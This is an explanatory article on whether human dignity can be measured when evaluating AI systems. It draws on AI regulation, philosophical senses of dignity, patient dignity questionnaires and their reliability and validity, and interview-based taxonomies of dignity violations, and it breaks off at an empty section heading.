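# Can dignity be measured when evaluating AI systems?

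## What dignity means and what measuring it involves

Dignity is a person's worth, and the word also covers the respect that worth calls for and the person's own sense of having it. The preamble to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights refers to dignity, and lawmakers now include it in rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Healthcare researchers have spent more than two decades trying to measure it, mostly among people who are dying or live in care homes. Developers who want to know how their AI systems treat people face a similar task, because a reply can be correct and still treat the person badly.

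Suppose a 74-year-old retired engineer asks an AI system whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. The system replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these medicines, that paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller, and that a pharmacist can check the exact combination. The advice is correct, but the reply opens with "Well done for asking!", explains that blood pressure is "how hard your blood pushes", and ends by suggesting that a son or daughter read the answer too. Checks for factual errors and dangerous advice would miss this condescension. An evaluator could ask the engineer, who may feel insulted or may not have noticed. Trained raters could read the reply, if they can agree on what condescension is, or a program could count stock phrases. These methods would sometimes produce different results, and researchers disagree over which, if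 any, would measure dignity.

### Dignity in AI law and guidelines

The question has some urgency because lawmakers have used the word "dignity" without defining it. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, counted six mentions in the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets conditions on others. Several are in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the binding articles. Recital 28 cites respect for human dignity as a Union value in justifying the ban on manipulative AI. Recital 31 treats dignity as a right that social scoring (rating people on their behaviour across unrelated parts of life) may violate. Dignity is also a right in recital 48, on how to classify a system as high-risk, and recital 58, on systems that decide who receives public benefits. None of these passages explains what would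 count as an infringement or how to detect one. Teo (2025), in *Human dignity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found the role of dignity in the law "unclear and inconsistent".

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, invokes human dignity twice more, both times in relation to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. For the intimate images, it also describes a rule that a court could apply, which depends on whether a realistic depiction shows particular parts of the body or sexual activity, and whether the person depicted consented. Dignity is among the reasons for the ban, but the rule tests for consent and visible content.

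Japan's 2019 principles of human-centric AI include human dignity but set no direct penalty for violations, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Rueda and colleagues point out that the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* uses dignity as a heading for risks as different as nudging, criminal sentencing and surveillance. Reviews of AI ethics guidelines rank dignity among the most common principles, though the guidelines often leave it undefined.

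*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) argues that because dignity is hard to define, measure or test for, it is unclear how developers can build it into a design. The paper also describes one attempt to help them, the Dignity Lens, which directs developers to consider users' basic human dignity, their dignity of choice, their experience of dignity and the dignity of work. To compare two systems, a developer would still need a way to tell which did better in each of these areas.

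### The senses of dignity

Part of the difficulty is that "dignity" has two meanings, rank and a worth that all persons share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither the word nor its Latin and French counterparts had any stable use in the second sense until about 1830–1850. Before then it mostly meant rank, and Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defined it as "rank of elevation". By 1948 the egalitarian meaning was common enough for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to rest on it, but the older meaning is still in use.

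Rueda and colleagues group the older uses as status dignity, which some people have and others lack. It can depend on rank, as with an aristocrat who behaves as the position demands, or on comportment, meaning good manners and composure. It can also depend on merit, which people earn by acting virtuously and with a high sense of their own worth. Intrinsic dignity, by contrast, is the worth that every human being has equally and that nothing can increase or take away. Christians have based it on the belief that God created humans in his image. Immanuel Kant based it on the human capacity to reason and to give oneself moral rules, and concluded that nobody may treat a person merely as a means.

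Healthcare researchers mostly use a different concept of dignity. *Analysis of the construct of dignity and content validity* (Albers, Pasman and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes basic dignity, which is inherent, from personal dignity, which is a person's own sense of worth and of being respected. Illness, circumstances and other people can raise or lower personal dignity. *Validity and reliability of the Mandarin version of Patient Dignity Inventory* (Li, Wang and Ho, 2018) makes nearly the same distinction, calling the two kinds absolute and relative dignity, but puts more emphasis on social roles as the source of relative dignity.

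Writers on care most often cite Lennart Nordenfelt's classification of four varieties of dignity. Nordenfelt, a Swedish philosopher, developed it in the early 2000s for a European research project on dignity and older people. The care-home example in the table comes from Kane and de Vries (2016), *Dignity in long-term care*, and the Socrates example comes from Pageau, Fiasse and colleagues (2023), *Care of the older person and the value of human dignity*, which Nordenfelt co-wrote.

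| Variety | What it rests on | Can it change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity of merit | Rank, office or social position | Yes, with the position | A king or a president |
| Dignity of moral stature | The person's own moral conduct | Yes, through the person's deeds | Socrates, who stayed in prison when he could have fled |
| Dignity of identity | Integrity of body and mind, autonomy, ties to others, and often self-image | Yes, through other people's acts, illness or ageing | A resident loses it when staff pull off the duvet and start washing without a word |
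| *Menschenwürde* (universal human dignity) | Being human | No | Everyone, to the same degree |

The label "merit" can mislead because Nordenfelt uses it for social position, whereas Rueda and colleagues use it for virtue, which Nordenfelt calls moral stature. In their 2023 revision, Pageau and colleagues avoid the word and refer instead to attributed dignities, such as offices and prizes, and dignities of excellence, which include moral, intellectual, artistic and athletic achievement. They keep human dignity and dignity of identity.

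Rank and excellence matter little in the engineer's case, since a person need not be eminent to deserve a civil answer. Similarly, in the 29 articles on care homes that Kane and de Vries reviewed, residents, relatives and staff thought about dignity mainly in terms of identity and *Menschenwürde*. These two kinds of dignity also depend on each other. In *Analyzing Dignity*, Leget (2013) sorts the concept into three versions rather than four, and argues from the debate over "dying with dignity" that each is only partly effective without the others. Intrinsic dignity explains why the engineer is owed respect, but the reply does not change it. The reply can damage dignity of identity, but without some idea of equal worth it is hard to say why that should trouble anyone except the engineer.

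This is also why nobody can score intrinsic dignity. A measure must be able to give different results for different people or occasions. On a perfect scale of intrinsic dignity, the user of a courteous system and the user of an abusive one would both always get full marks, so the marks would carry no information about either system. Rueda and colleagues similarly argue that unconditional worth cannot be degraded, so it is unclear how AI could threaten it. They add that, on a more charitable reading, people who complain of a violation most likely mean that someone was treated as if they had no such worth.

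On that reading, others may or may not treat the person as having equal worth, and the person may or may not feel that worth. Pageau and colleagues describe cases in which only one of the two is missing. In a nursing home, staff leave a man with Alzheimer's disease naked where everyone can see him. He doesn't understand what is happening and feels no humiliation, yet his relatives can rightly protest that he has lost his dignity. The reverse happens when disease disfigures someone who then feels a loss of dignity, though nobody has done anything wrong. Barclay's *In sickness and in dignity* (2016) defines patients as having dignity when they can live by their own standards and values, which doesn't fit neatly on either side. Under that definition, an engineer who takes pride in understanding technical matters would have grounds for complaint, while another user with the same tablets who wanted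 the simple version might have none.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Personal dignity, like intelligence and depression, is what psychologists and health researchers call a construct, a quality that they cannot observe directly and have to infer from answers or behaviour. To operationalize a construct is to define it by a procedure that yields a measurement. The best-known attempt for dignity is the Patient Dignity Inventory (PDI), a questionnaire that the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues developed for terminally ill patients. Patients rate 25 possible sources of distress, such as feeling a burden to others, from 1 ("not a problem") to 5 ("an overwhelming problem"). The ratings add up to a total between 25 and 125, with higher totals indicating more distress. The PDI therefore operationalizes distress related to dignity rather than dignity itself. Kane and de Vries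 found eight authors who agreed that undignified care is easier to describe than dignity, which is a reason to measure distress instead.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. A rater who calls the ibuprofen reply condescending on Monday and courteous on Tuesday is unreliable. For the original PDI, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between patients' totals on two occasions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations for single items ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, so the total is steadier than any one answer. Cronbach's alpha, another measure of reliability, rises as answers to different items correlate more closely. It was 0.93 for the original PDI. Whether the items should correlate depends on whether dignity is one thing or several.

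Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Raters who mark down every reply with short sentences may agree perfectly, but their scores would still be invalid as a measure of condescension. One common kind of evidence is correlation with related measures. Among 125 cancer patients in Taiwan, Li and colleagues found that the parts of their Mandarin PDI correlated with a depression questionnaire at between 0.25 and 0.54. Such correlations would be expected if the PDI measures distress about dignity, but also if it is partly a second depression questionnaire, so they are not enough on their own to show which is true.

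Content validity, a narrower term, means that a measure's items are relevant to the construct and cover all of it. Albers and colleagues used COSMIN, an international set of standards for judging health questionnaires, to test the PDI for this among people in the Netherlands who had written down their wishes for care at the end of life. About 2,500 people rated how far each item in an early version of the PDI could affect their sense of dignity in the last phase of life. About 2,400 others answered an open question about what would affect it. Most items were relevant. The weakest was changes in physical appearance, which only 12% of one group of respondents and 18% of the other thought would matter a lot or very much. Coverage was the larger problem, because people who answered the open question also mentioned the ability to communicate and the kind of care they received, and the PDI had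 no items for these. This gap matters for evaluating AI systems because a chat with one consists almost entirely of communication.

In AI evaluation, a benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules for comparing AI models. A benchmark for condescension might hold 500 health questions from adults of different ages, with a rule that deducts points for unrequested explanations of basic words. A model judge is a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. It might read the ibuprofen reply and answer yes or no to the question "Does this reply assume that the user cannot understand the subject?" That answer is itself a measurement, so a developer who relies on it needs to know whether the judge would give the same answer tomorrow, and whether its "yes" corresponds to what the engineer would recognise as an insult.

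### Four views of what a test could show

Researchers who build patient questionnaires, including Chochinov and Li and colleagues, in practice treat dignity as what the person reports, so only the engineer could judge the reply. Pageau and colleagues place dignity at least partly in treatment that other people can observe, so a reply could wrong the engineer even if the engineer liked it. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin and the psychologist Steven Pinker think the word is too vague to be useful and would drop it. Rueda and colleagues do not go that far, but they prefer the most concrete argument available, such as one about autonomy or discrimination. The remaining view is that scoring dignity leads to box-ticking, in which people meet the recorded indicator of a value without serving the value. This view comes from the ethics of care, which puts attention to the particular person ahead of general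 rules. Pageau and colleagues do not discuss scores, but they share the worry. They write that responsibility fades in institutions when staff are satisfied with completing tasks and pay no real attention to the person. Similarly, a developer could train a system never to write "Well done for asking!" and leave it just as likely to assume that a 74-year-old needs help reading the answer.

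## Patient questionnaires and the view that dignity is what the person reports

Researchers who want to measure personal dignity usually ask the person, and they consider no other method better. A nurse can check that staff drew the curtain during a wash, but only the patient knows whether that was enough to protect their dignity. Similarly, a rater could not tell the retired engineer's conversation from that of a user who welcomed the simple explanation, because the words in both would be identical. On this view, if the engineer and the rater disagree about whether the conversation respected the engineer's dignity, the engineer is right.

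Johnston, Flemming and colleagues (2017), in *Patient reported outcome measures for measuring dignity*, argue on practical grounds that patients have to be the main source of information, partly because their answers reveal problems that medical records miss. Relatives or staff can answer for a patient, but they may misjudge what the patient feels. Their search covered ten years of research on palliative care, which aims to give people with incurable illness the best possible quality of life, and from 7,845 articles they kept eight thoroughly tested questionnaires. What patients report about dignity can also have grave consequences. According to Buchok, Chochinov and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Dignity among People Admitted to Psychiatric Wards*, people who choose medical assistance in dying cite loss of dignity in 50–60% of cases, more often than any other reason.

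There is also a moral argument for this view. An expert who told the engineer that the ibuprofen reply was respectful, whatever the engineer felt, would be assuming that the engineer couldn't judge, which was also the problem with the reply.

The view is hardest to apply to people who cannot answer. Johnston and colleagues warn that if patients are too ill or confused to fill in a questionnaire, researchers may get answers only from those with milder problems. The man with Alzheimer's disease whom staff left naked would have no score. In AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent is the user who gives up halfway through a conversation and never sees the survey.

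### From interviews to the Patient Dignity Inventory

Chochinov's group began by interviewing patients with advanced cancer about how they understood dignity, and in 2002 published a model of dignity in the terminally ill based on the answers. The model has three themes. Illness-related concerns, such as symptoms and the loss of independence, come from the disease. The dignity-conserving repertoire is what a person draws on to keep a sense of worth, such as a feeling that life has meaning. The social dignity inventory covers how other people add to or take away from a person's dignity, and includes the fear of being a burden to them. An AI system that answers questions has the most influence on this social theme and little on the course of an illness.

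In the same year the group published a survey of 213 cancer patients in two palliative care units in Winnipeg, all with less than six months to live. Each patient rated their sense of dignity on a seven-point scale. Only 16, or 7.5%, indicated that loss of dignity was a great concern. These 16 were much more likely than the rest to report psychological distress, severe symptoms, dependence on others and a loss of the will to live. A nurse couldn't learn from a single rating what had caused the loss.

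Chochinov, Kristjanson and colleagues (2006), in *Dignity in the Terminally Ill*, then turned the model's themes into 22 statements and asked 211 palliative care patients whether each issue did or could affect their sense of dignity. Patients most often said yes to "not being treated with respect or understanding" and "feeling a burden to others", at 87.1% each. Because the question covered what *could* affect dignity, the figure for disrespect may include patients who had not experienced it.

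The PDI followed two years later. It has 25 items, each matching a theme or sub-theme of the model, and patients rate from 1 to 5 how much of a problem each has been "within the last few days". *The Patient Dignity Inventory* (Chochinov, Hassard and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of it with 253 palliative care patients in Winnipeg, Calgary and Perth. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, produced five groups, or factors. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93 for the whole questionnaire and lower within each factor.

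| Factor | Examples of items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom distress | Physically distressing symptoms; feeling anxious | 0.80 |
| Existential distress | No longer feeling like who I was; not feeling worthwhile or valued; feeling a burden to others | 0.83 |
| Dependency | Not able to attend to bodily functions; feeling of reduced privacy | 0.77 |
| Peace of mind | Feeling of unfinished business; concerns about spiritual life | 0.63 |
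| Social support | Not being treated with respect; not feeling supported by health-care providers, or by friends or family | 0.70 |

The five factors together accounted for 58% of the variation in patients' answers, so a good deal of what patients reported was specific to individual items. Social support, the factor most closely related to how other people treat the patient, has only three of the 25 items.

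### What a total can hide

Because the total is a sum, very different answers can produce the same number. Suppose one patient rates five items 4 (a major problem) and the other twenty items 1. The total is 5 × 4 + 20 × 1 = 40. A second patient rates fifteen items 2 (a slight problem) and ten items 1, which gives 15 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 40. The first patient may feel worthless, disrespected and abandoned by friends, family and staff, while the second has fifteen slight problems.

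Some researchers count a total above 50 as a significant loss of dignity, and neither patient's total is that high. A patient with six overwhelming problems and no others would total 49. If all three social support items were overwhelming problems and nothing else was a problem, the total would be 37. A user whom an AI system had treated as badly as possible could therefore score below the PDI cutoff for a significant loss of dignity.

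In *Factors influencing dignity impairment in elderly patients with incontinence-associated dermatitis*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this cut-off in 42 Chinese hospitals. Of 372 patients with a skin condition caused by incontinence, 131 scored above 50, and the researchers reported that 35% had impaired dignity. They gave no reason for choosing 50, and a cut-off of 45 or 55 would have given a different percentage. They also excluded five questionnaires because the answers were at the maximum or minimum. This is a common precaution against careless answering, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients are the authority on their own dignity, since a patient who gives the lowest rating throughout may have no problems.

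In *A study of the mediating effect of self-perceived burden*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the range of totals as 0 to 125 and count a total below 25 as no damage to dignity, 25–50 as mild damage, 50–75 as moderate and 75–125 as severe. But the lowest rating on each of the 25 items is 1, so nobody can total less than 25, and a patient who marks every item "not a problem" would count as having mildly damaged dignity. All 229 of their disabled patients in Sichuan therefore fell into the damage bands, with 64.19% in the mild band, 27.08% in the moderate and 8.73% in the severe. The researchers concluded that disabled patients generally experience impaired dignity, but with these bands they would have reached the same conclusion about any group of people.

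Chochinov and colleagues describe a different use for the PDI, which is to help patients disclose distress and perhaps start a conversation about it. A nurse who sees a 4 next to "not being treated with respect" can ask what happened without needing the total. Buchok and colleagues, who gave the PDI to 97 patients on psychiatric wards in Winnipeg, used no cut-off and also reported the items separately. The average total was 61.7. Anxiety, worry about the future and lack of control over life were the worst problems, with averages above 3, while feeling unsupported by healthcare providers averaged below 2. The total therefore reflected the patients' troubles more than the staff's conduct. Patients with moderate to severe depression had an average total of 74.7, compared with 43.7 for the others.

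A developer ranking two AI systems has a stronger reason than a nurse to want a single score. But the developer would still need to check the separate answers to learn whether a low score came from disrespect or from something unrelated to the system.

### Questionnaires for people who are not dying

The Jacelon Attributed Dignity Scale is for older adults, mainly those living in their own homes. *Psychometric Properties of the Greek Version of the Inpatient Dignity Scale* (Gkarliaridou, Matziou and colleagues, 2026) lists its subjects as self-esteem, self-respect and respect towards others. The PDI has no equivalent of respect towards others. Including it makes dignity depend partly on how people behave, which brings the scale closer to Nordenfelt's dignity of moral stature.

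Researchers in Japan and the United Kingdom developed the Inpatient Dignity Scale in 2019. Patients answer 16 questions about how strongly they expect certain forms of respect and 18 about how satisfied they are with what they received. Both sets cover four areas: respect as a human being, respect for personal feelings and time, respect for privacy, and respect for autonomy. Patients answer each question on a scale from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings.

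Asking about expectations separately helps with a weakness of self-report, which is that patients can give the same satisfaction score after very different experiences. Suppose two patients both rate their satisfaction with privacy at 3, but one expected a great deal (5) and the other very little (2). The first was let down, while the second got more than they expected. However, Gkarliaridou and colleagues treat a higher score in either the expectations or the satisfaction section as a higher level of perceived dignity. This is hard to accept for expectations, because a patient can expect respect and never get it.

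Researchers tested a Greek translation with 280 people on dialysis at three hospitals in Athens. Expectations averaged 4.7 for respect as a human being and 4.3 for privacy, the lowest of the four areas. Satisfaction ranged from 4.5 for respect as a human being to 4.0 for autonomy. It also correlated with patients' ratings of how caring the staff were, with coefficients between 0.30 and 0.58 depending on the area. This is reasonable evidence that the answers are related to how staff treated patients. The researchers dropped one expectation item that correlated slightly negatively with the others in its group, which raised that group's alpha from 0.45 to 0.71.

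The high satisfaction scores call for some caution. The researchers chose hospitals where they held professional positions and handed out the questionnaires themselves, and patients filled them in during the second or third hour of a dialysis session. Patients returned the forms in closed envelopes, but they still had reason to avoid criticising the staff they depended on for treatment. Users of an AI system don't depend on it in this way, though some may hesitate to criticise a system that asks for a rating mid-conversation.

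### How well researchers have tested these questionnaires

Two systematic reviews applied the COSMIN standards to dignity questionnaires and largely agreed. Lam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-report instruments for measuring patient dignity*, found eleven instruments and recommended three, each for a different population: the PDI for adults in palliative care, the Jacelon scale for older people living in the community, and the Inpatient Dignity Scale for hospital patients receiving daily care. Fuseini, Redley and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological quality of dignity-related patient reported outcome measures*, included six papers, all on acute hospitals, and recommended the PDI and the Inpatient Dignity Scale. Lam and colleagues had not recommended the PDI for that setting.

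Both reviews approved these questionnaires mostly for the content and internal consistency of their items. But Lam and colleagues found that most instruments lacked adequate studies of reliability, measurement error, responsiveness or cross-cultural validity. In Fuseini and colleagues' review, no instrument met the standard for measurement error, responsiveness, cross-cultural validity or criterion validity.

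Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted best measure of the same thing, as when engineers check a cheap thermometer against a laboratory one. Dignity has no such measure. People who hold that dignity is what the person reports could answer that none is possible, because the report is already the best evidence. This is consistent, but it leaves them with no outside standard for choosing between two questionnaires that give different results.

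Measurement error, the part of a score that comes from chance, can account for a sizeable change in one patient's PDI total. Suppose that totals have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 22 points, as in Tang and colleagues' sample, and that the correlation between two occasions is 0.85, as in Chochinov's. These figures come from different groups of patients, so the result is only an illustration. The standard error of one person's total is then 22 × √(1 − 0.85), or about 8.5 points. A change in that total must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 8.5, or about 24 points, to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level, so a fall from 60 to 45 could be due to chance alone.

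Average scores vary less than individual scores because chance errors partly cancel out. For the average change among 100 people, the same threshold is about 2.4 points. An evaluator with a similar questionnaire could therefore compare two AI systems across hundreds of users, but could say little about whether a particular user felt worse from one day to the next.

### Whether scores change when something changes

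Responsiveness is a measure's ability to detect real change. Developers would depend on it to tell whether a new version of a system treats people better than the old one. The best-known test of it comes from a trial of dignity therapy, a short treatment that Chochinov designed for people near the end of life. A therapist asks patients about their life history, the roles they have had, what they are proud of and what they still want to say to their families. The therapist then has a recording of the conversation typed up and edited into a document that patients can leave to anyone they choose.

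*Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* (2011) reports a randomised trial in Canada, the United States and Australia. Chochinov and his colleagues assigned 441 patients to dignity therapy, standard palliative care, or client-centred care, in which a nurse talked with them about their illness and present concerns. Deaths and declining health left 326 to complete the study. Patients filled in the PDI and several other questionnaires at the start and about 7 to 10 days later. Staff the patients had not met collected the final answers.

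The three groups did not differ significantly in how their PDI ratings changed, or on any other measure of distress. The investigators attributed this to floor effects, meaning that most patients had reported so little distress at the start that their scores had little room to fall. That explanation is convincing for the item on respect, which averaged between 1.12 and 1.19 in the three groups, where 1 is the lowest rating. It is less convincing for the total. In the dignity therapy group, the average item ratings add up to about 44 both before and after therapy, and that total could have dropped by 19 points. Much of that room was in items such as physical symptoms and being unable to keep up usual routines, which a conversation about one's life could hardly be expected to improve.

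In the 2006 survey, nearly nine in ten palliative care patients thought disrespect did or could affect their dignity, but when the trial asked about respect, hardly anyone said disrespect was currently a problem. The same could happen when users rate an AI system. If most users are treated with ordinary courtesy, nearly all of them will give the best rating, and a survey will need many respondents or finer questions to find the few conversations that went wrong.

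After the trial, patients also rated their treatment in a separate survey, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The dignity therapy group gave an average of 3.52 to the statement that treatment had increased their sense of dignity, compared with 3.09 for standard care and 3.11 for client-centred care, a significant difference. But 3.52 is only about halfway between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". Patients also knew which treatment they had received, and gratitude for the document may have raised some ratings. Attention alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since client-centred care involved the same number of meetings.

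The same patients' ratings of their current problems showed no benefit from the treatment, but their judgements of the treatment itself showed some. Anyone who says that dignity is what the person reports has to choose between these two kinds of report or explain why both count. The trial also excluded anyone with cognitive impairment, and 42% of the 1,513 patients whom staff assessed were ineligible, mostly because they were too ill.

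The Australian palliative care service CareSearch lists reviews on dignity in its *Review collection*, updated in June 2026. The list includes five meta-analyses of dignity therapy from 2019 onwards and a 2024 review by Anagnostou whose title states that the therapy improves patients' well-being. Better well-being would be evidence in favour of the therapy, but it would not show that a dignity questionnaire can detect an improvement in dignity.

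*Distinct trajectories of PDI-measured dignity-related distress and associated factors Among ICU survivors* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that PDI totals can change. Patients in Sichuan answered the questionnaire as they left intensive care, and again after 3, 7 and 14 days. Among the 284 who answered all four times, about 74% started with low totals that fell gradually, and 26% started with high totals that fell quickly. This suggests that floor effects did play a part in the dignity therapy trial, because scores fell fastest among patients who started with more distress. But every patient was recovering from a critical illness, and there was no comparison group. The totals may have fallen because people could breathe and walk more easily, whether or not anyone treated them with more respect.

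### Short scales of felt respect

Researchers outside medicine have written shorter questionnaires about how a person felt during a particular encounter. Wein and colleagues, in *Measuring felt respect for dignity in service interactions* (2022), asked 717 people in the United States, Morocco and China about a recent interaction with a medical professional, a financial service provider, or the police or security forces. Respondents rated whether they felt treated with dignity, listened to, respected, valued and supported. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.91 overall and above 0.7 in each country and each setting. Scores did not converge with a scale of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, which is some evidence that people were not just being polite.

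The high alpha is unsurprising because "respected", "valued" and "treated with dignity" are nearly synonyms, so answers to them should agree. The scale probably captures one general feeling about an encounter quite well, but it wouldn't show an evaluator what caused that feeling.

Aid organisations have similar questionnaires for people who take part in their programmes. The Pulte Institute's *Measuring respect for human dignity* describes a ten-item scale that researchers tried out in India, Niger, the Philippines and Zambia. Catholic Relief Services, the agency behind the scale, explains that dignity is inherent in everyone, so the scale measures respect for dignity and not dignity itself (CRS, 2025). IDinsight's *A Measuring Guide For Dignity* (2025), which compares nine such instruments for the staff of non-profit organisations, makes the same distinction. It also cautions that any particular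 score is hard to call high or low, and recommends comparing groups or following scores over time, which would have avoided the impossible "no damage" band in the Sichuan study.

The guide describes an "expectation problem" in which people judge respect by what they are used to, so those who have learned to expect little may report no violation where others would be outraged. One remedy is to ask first what minimum level of respect a person should receive in that setting. The Inpatient Dignity Scale does something similar with its questions on expectations.

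*Establishing a Dignity Scale* (Pirson, Piedmont and colleagues, 2023) presents a scale for workplaces. It defines dignity as an unconditional belief in the intrinsic value of life, and measures it through a person's own sense of worth, behaviour that honours or violates that worth, and how far an organisation's culture protects its members' dignity. Although the definition refers to intrinsic value, the scale measures whether people believe in their equal worth and whether others act accordingly, not how much worth they have.

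Some of this material would make sense after a conversation with an AI system, and some would not.

| Questionnaire | Could follow an AI conversation | Belongs to illness or another setting |
|---|---|---|
| PDI | Not being treated with respect; not feeling worthwhile or valued; feeling of not having control; feeling of reduced privacy | Physical symptoms; bodily functions; tasks of daily living; changed appearance; fighting the illness |
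| Inpatient Dignity Scale | Expected and actual respect for the person, for feelings and time, and for autonomy | Privacy during hospital care |
| Jacelon scale | Little, since self-esteem and self-respect depend on much more than one conversation | Respect towards others |
| Wein and colleagues' scale | All five items | None |
| Pirson and colleagues' scale | Behaviour that honours or violates a person's worth | The culture of an employer |

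Two PDI items are harder to classify. "Feeling a burden to others" seems to concern illness, but the ibuprofen reply could make the engineer feel that way by suggesting that a son or daughter should read the answer too. "Not being able to think clearly" is a symptom in a hospital, but after the conversation it might reflect how the system had addressed the engineer. The items would also need a new time frame. Over "the last few days" the engineer will have dealt with a pharmacist, a bank and several relatives, so a rating for the whole period couldn't be traced to the AI system. Wein and colleagues avoid this by asking about one recent interaction.

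Suppose the engineer rates the five items from 1 to 7 straight after the conversation. The answer was correct and complete, so they give "listened to" and "supported" a 6 each. The tone was galling, so they give "respected" a 2, and "valued" and "treated with dignity" a 3 each. The average is 4, the midpoint of the scale, and an evaluator who kept only the average would see no sign of a problem. An extra question about whether the reply had assumed too little knowledge would probably have revealed it, but the evaluator would have had to suspect condescension beforehand to include that question.

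## Interviews, observation and the view that dignity lies in how a person is treated

People who hold that dignity lies in how a person is treated would examine the ibuprofen reply itself instead of surveying the engineer. On their view, "Well done for asking!" was condescending whether or not the engineer noticed.

Patients sometimes cannot remember how staff treated them, even shortly afterwards. In *Reliability, feasibility, and validity of the quality of interactions schedule (QuIS)*, McLean, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) watched 185 contacts between hospital patients and staff and asked the patients about each one within an hour. The patients could not remember 30 of them. The researchers had excluded anyone who lacked the capacity to consent, so the share forgotten would probably be higher among all patients on a ward.

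Some people who could complain about their treatment don't. *Exploring Evidence for Disrespect and Abuse in Facility-Based Childbirth* (Bowser and Hill, 2010) describes a maternity ward in the Dominican Republic where observers watched staff deliver babies roughly and with great force. The observers then interviewed the mothers, some of whom had not yet seen their babies. The women were grateful, and their comments included "This is the best place to have a baby". The ward would have scored well on a satisfaction survey. But gratitude for a safe delivery is poor evidence that the roughness was acceptable, even if the women knew what the alternatives were and meant what they said, as a defender of self-report could argue.

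Focusing on treatment is also practical, because treatment is something nurses and developers can change. A nurse cannot cure the illness that makes a patient feel worthless, but can explain a procedure before starting it. Similarly, a developer cannot change whether a user is ill or lonely, but can change what the system writes.

An observer recording conduct has to know which acts to look for. Researchers have mostly identified these acts by asking people about times when someone violated their dignity.

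### What people describe in interviews

Jacobson (2009), in *A taxonomy of dignity*, drew up an unusually full list from earlier literature and 64 interviews, mostly in Toronto. Some participants were homeless or had psychiatric or addiction diagnoses, some served people in these situations, and others worked in health and human rights. Jacobson used grounded theory, a method in which the researcher derives categories from the interviews, compares each new account with earlier ones, and stops when the categories fit them all.

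Jacobson separates human dignity, which corresponds to intrinsic dignity, from social dignity, which people create or damage in their dealings with one another. Social dignity includes a person's self-respect and the respect others show them through their behaviour. Jacobson identified 24 ways of violating social dignity from the interviews and lists them individually, but they fall roughly into four groups.

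| Group | Jacobson's terms | One of them defined |
|---|---|---|
| Slights in speech or attention | Rudeness, indifference, condescension, dismissal, diminishment, disregard, contempt | Condescension: talking down to someone, or speaking to an adult "like a child" |
| Judgements about what kind of person someone is | Grouping, labelling, vilification, suspicion, discrimination, revulsion, exclusion | Grouping: seeing someone only as a member of a collective |
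| Using a person | Objectification, trickery, exploitation | Trickery: taunting, lying or manipulating for gain or advantage |
| Power over a person's body or life | Dependence, intrusion, restriction, deprivation, bullying, assault, abjection | Intrusion: crossing someone's bodily or personal boundaries |

The ibuprofen reply would count as condescension, and also as grouping if the system simplified its answer only because the engineer was 74. Jacobson found that violations often occur together, so an evaluator who adds them up could count one sentence twice.

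A violation of dignity is more likely when one person is vulnerable, for instance sick, ashamed or confused; when the other is hostile, prejudiced or impatient; when one has more power or knowledge than the other; when the setting is rigid, stressful and short of resources; and when the wider society is unequal. None of these conditions makes a violation certain, but an evaluator could use them to choose test cases. If every simulated user is calm, healthy and well informed, the test will probably miss the conversations in which a system does the most damage.

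Jacobson thinks an act violates dignity only if someone perceives it and gives it that meaning. People who are already vulnerable may take a minor slight as a violation. The person who perceives the act can be an observer, so this view can cover cases like the man with Alzheimer's disease whom staff left naked. But an evaluator who codes conduct must still interpret it, so this approach moves the judgement from the patient to the observer without removing it.

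Jacobson deliberately recruited people who were likely to have suffered violations, which helps in finding many kinds of mistreatment but makes it hard to tell how common each kind is. Jacobson suspects that participants talked so much about their standing as citizens because of budget cuts in Ontario in the 1990s. When other researchers used the taxonomy to survey health professionals about end-of-life care, the answers formed six broader factors: dehumanization, humiliation, inattentiveness, control, demonization and manipulation. *Dignity Violations and Barriers to Dignity Assurance for Terminally Ill Patients* reports that respondents considered such behaviour comparatively rare, though they were describing places where they and their colleagues worked.

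Older people and hospital patients make some of the same complaints in interviews. *The meaning of dignity for older adults* brings together ten studies and identifies four themes. One is the fear of "becoming a nobody" and the need for acknowledgement, which is close to what Jacobson calls disregard, making someone invisible or voiceless. Another is feeling trapped, which resembles restriction. The participants also tried to hide their symptoms, and one 89-year-old woman did not tell her sons about her pain because "that doesn't help anyone". People who keep pain from their families may well be reluctant to complain to a nurse they depend on.

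In Australia, Walsh and Kowanko interviewed five patients and four nurses from an acute hospital. According to *Nurses' Actions of Maintaining Patient Dignity*, both groups mentioned respect, privacy and control. Only the nurses mentioned advocacy and time, and only the patients mentioned choice, humour and matter-of-factness. With nine participants, these differences may be due to chance, but a patient with an embarrassing condition could plausibly value a nurse's matter-of-fact manner more than the nurse realises.

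Across these studies, people object to being ignored, being exposed and having decisions made for them. Jacobson's participants and dementia researchers also single out talking to an adult like a child. Jacobson's participants associated other acts with particular settings, such as assault with closed places like jails and family homes, and rudeness and indifference with shops, restaurants and street corners. Bowser and Hill point out that a smile, eye contact and a handshake from a male health worker may be disrespectful to a woman in one culture and ordinary courtesy in another.

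### Turning complaints into a checklist

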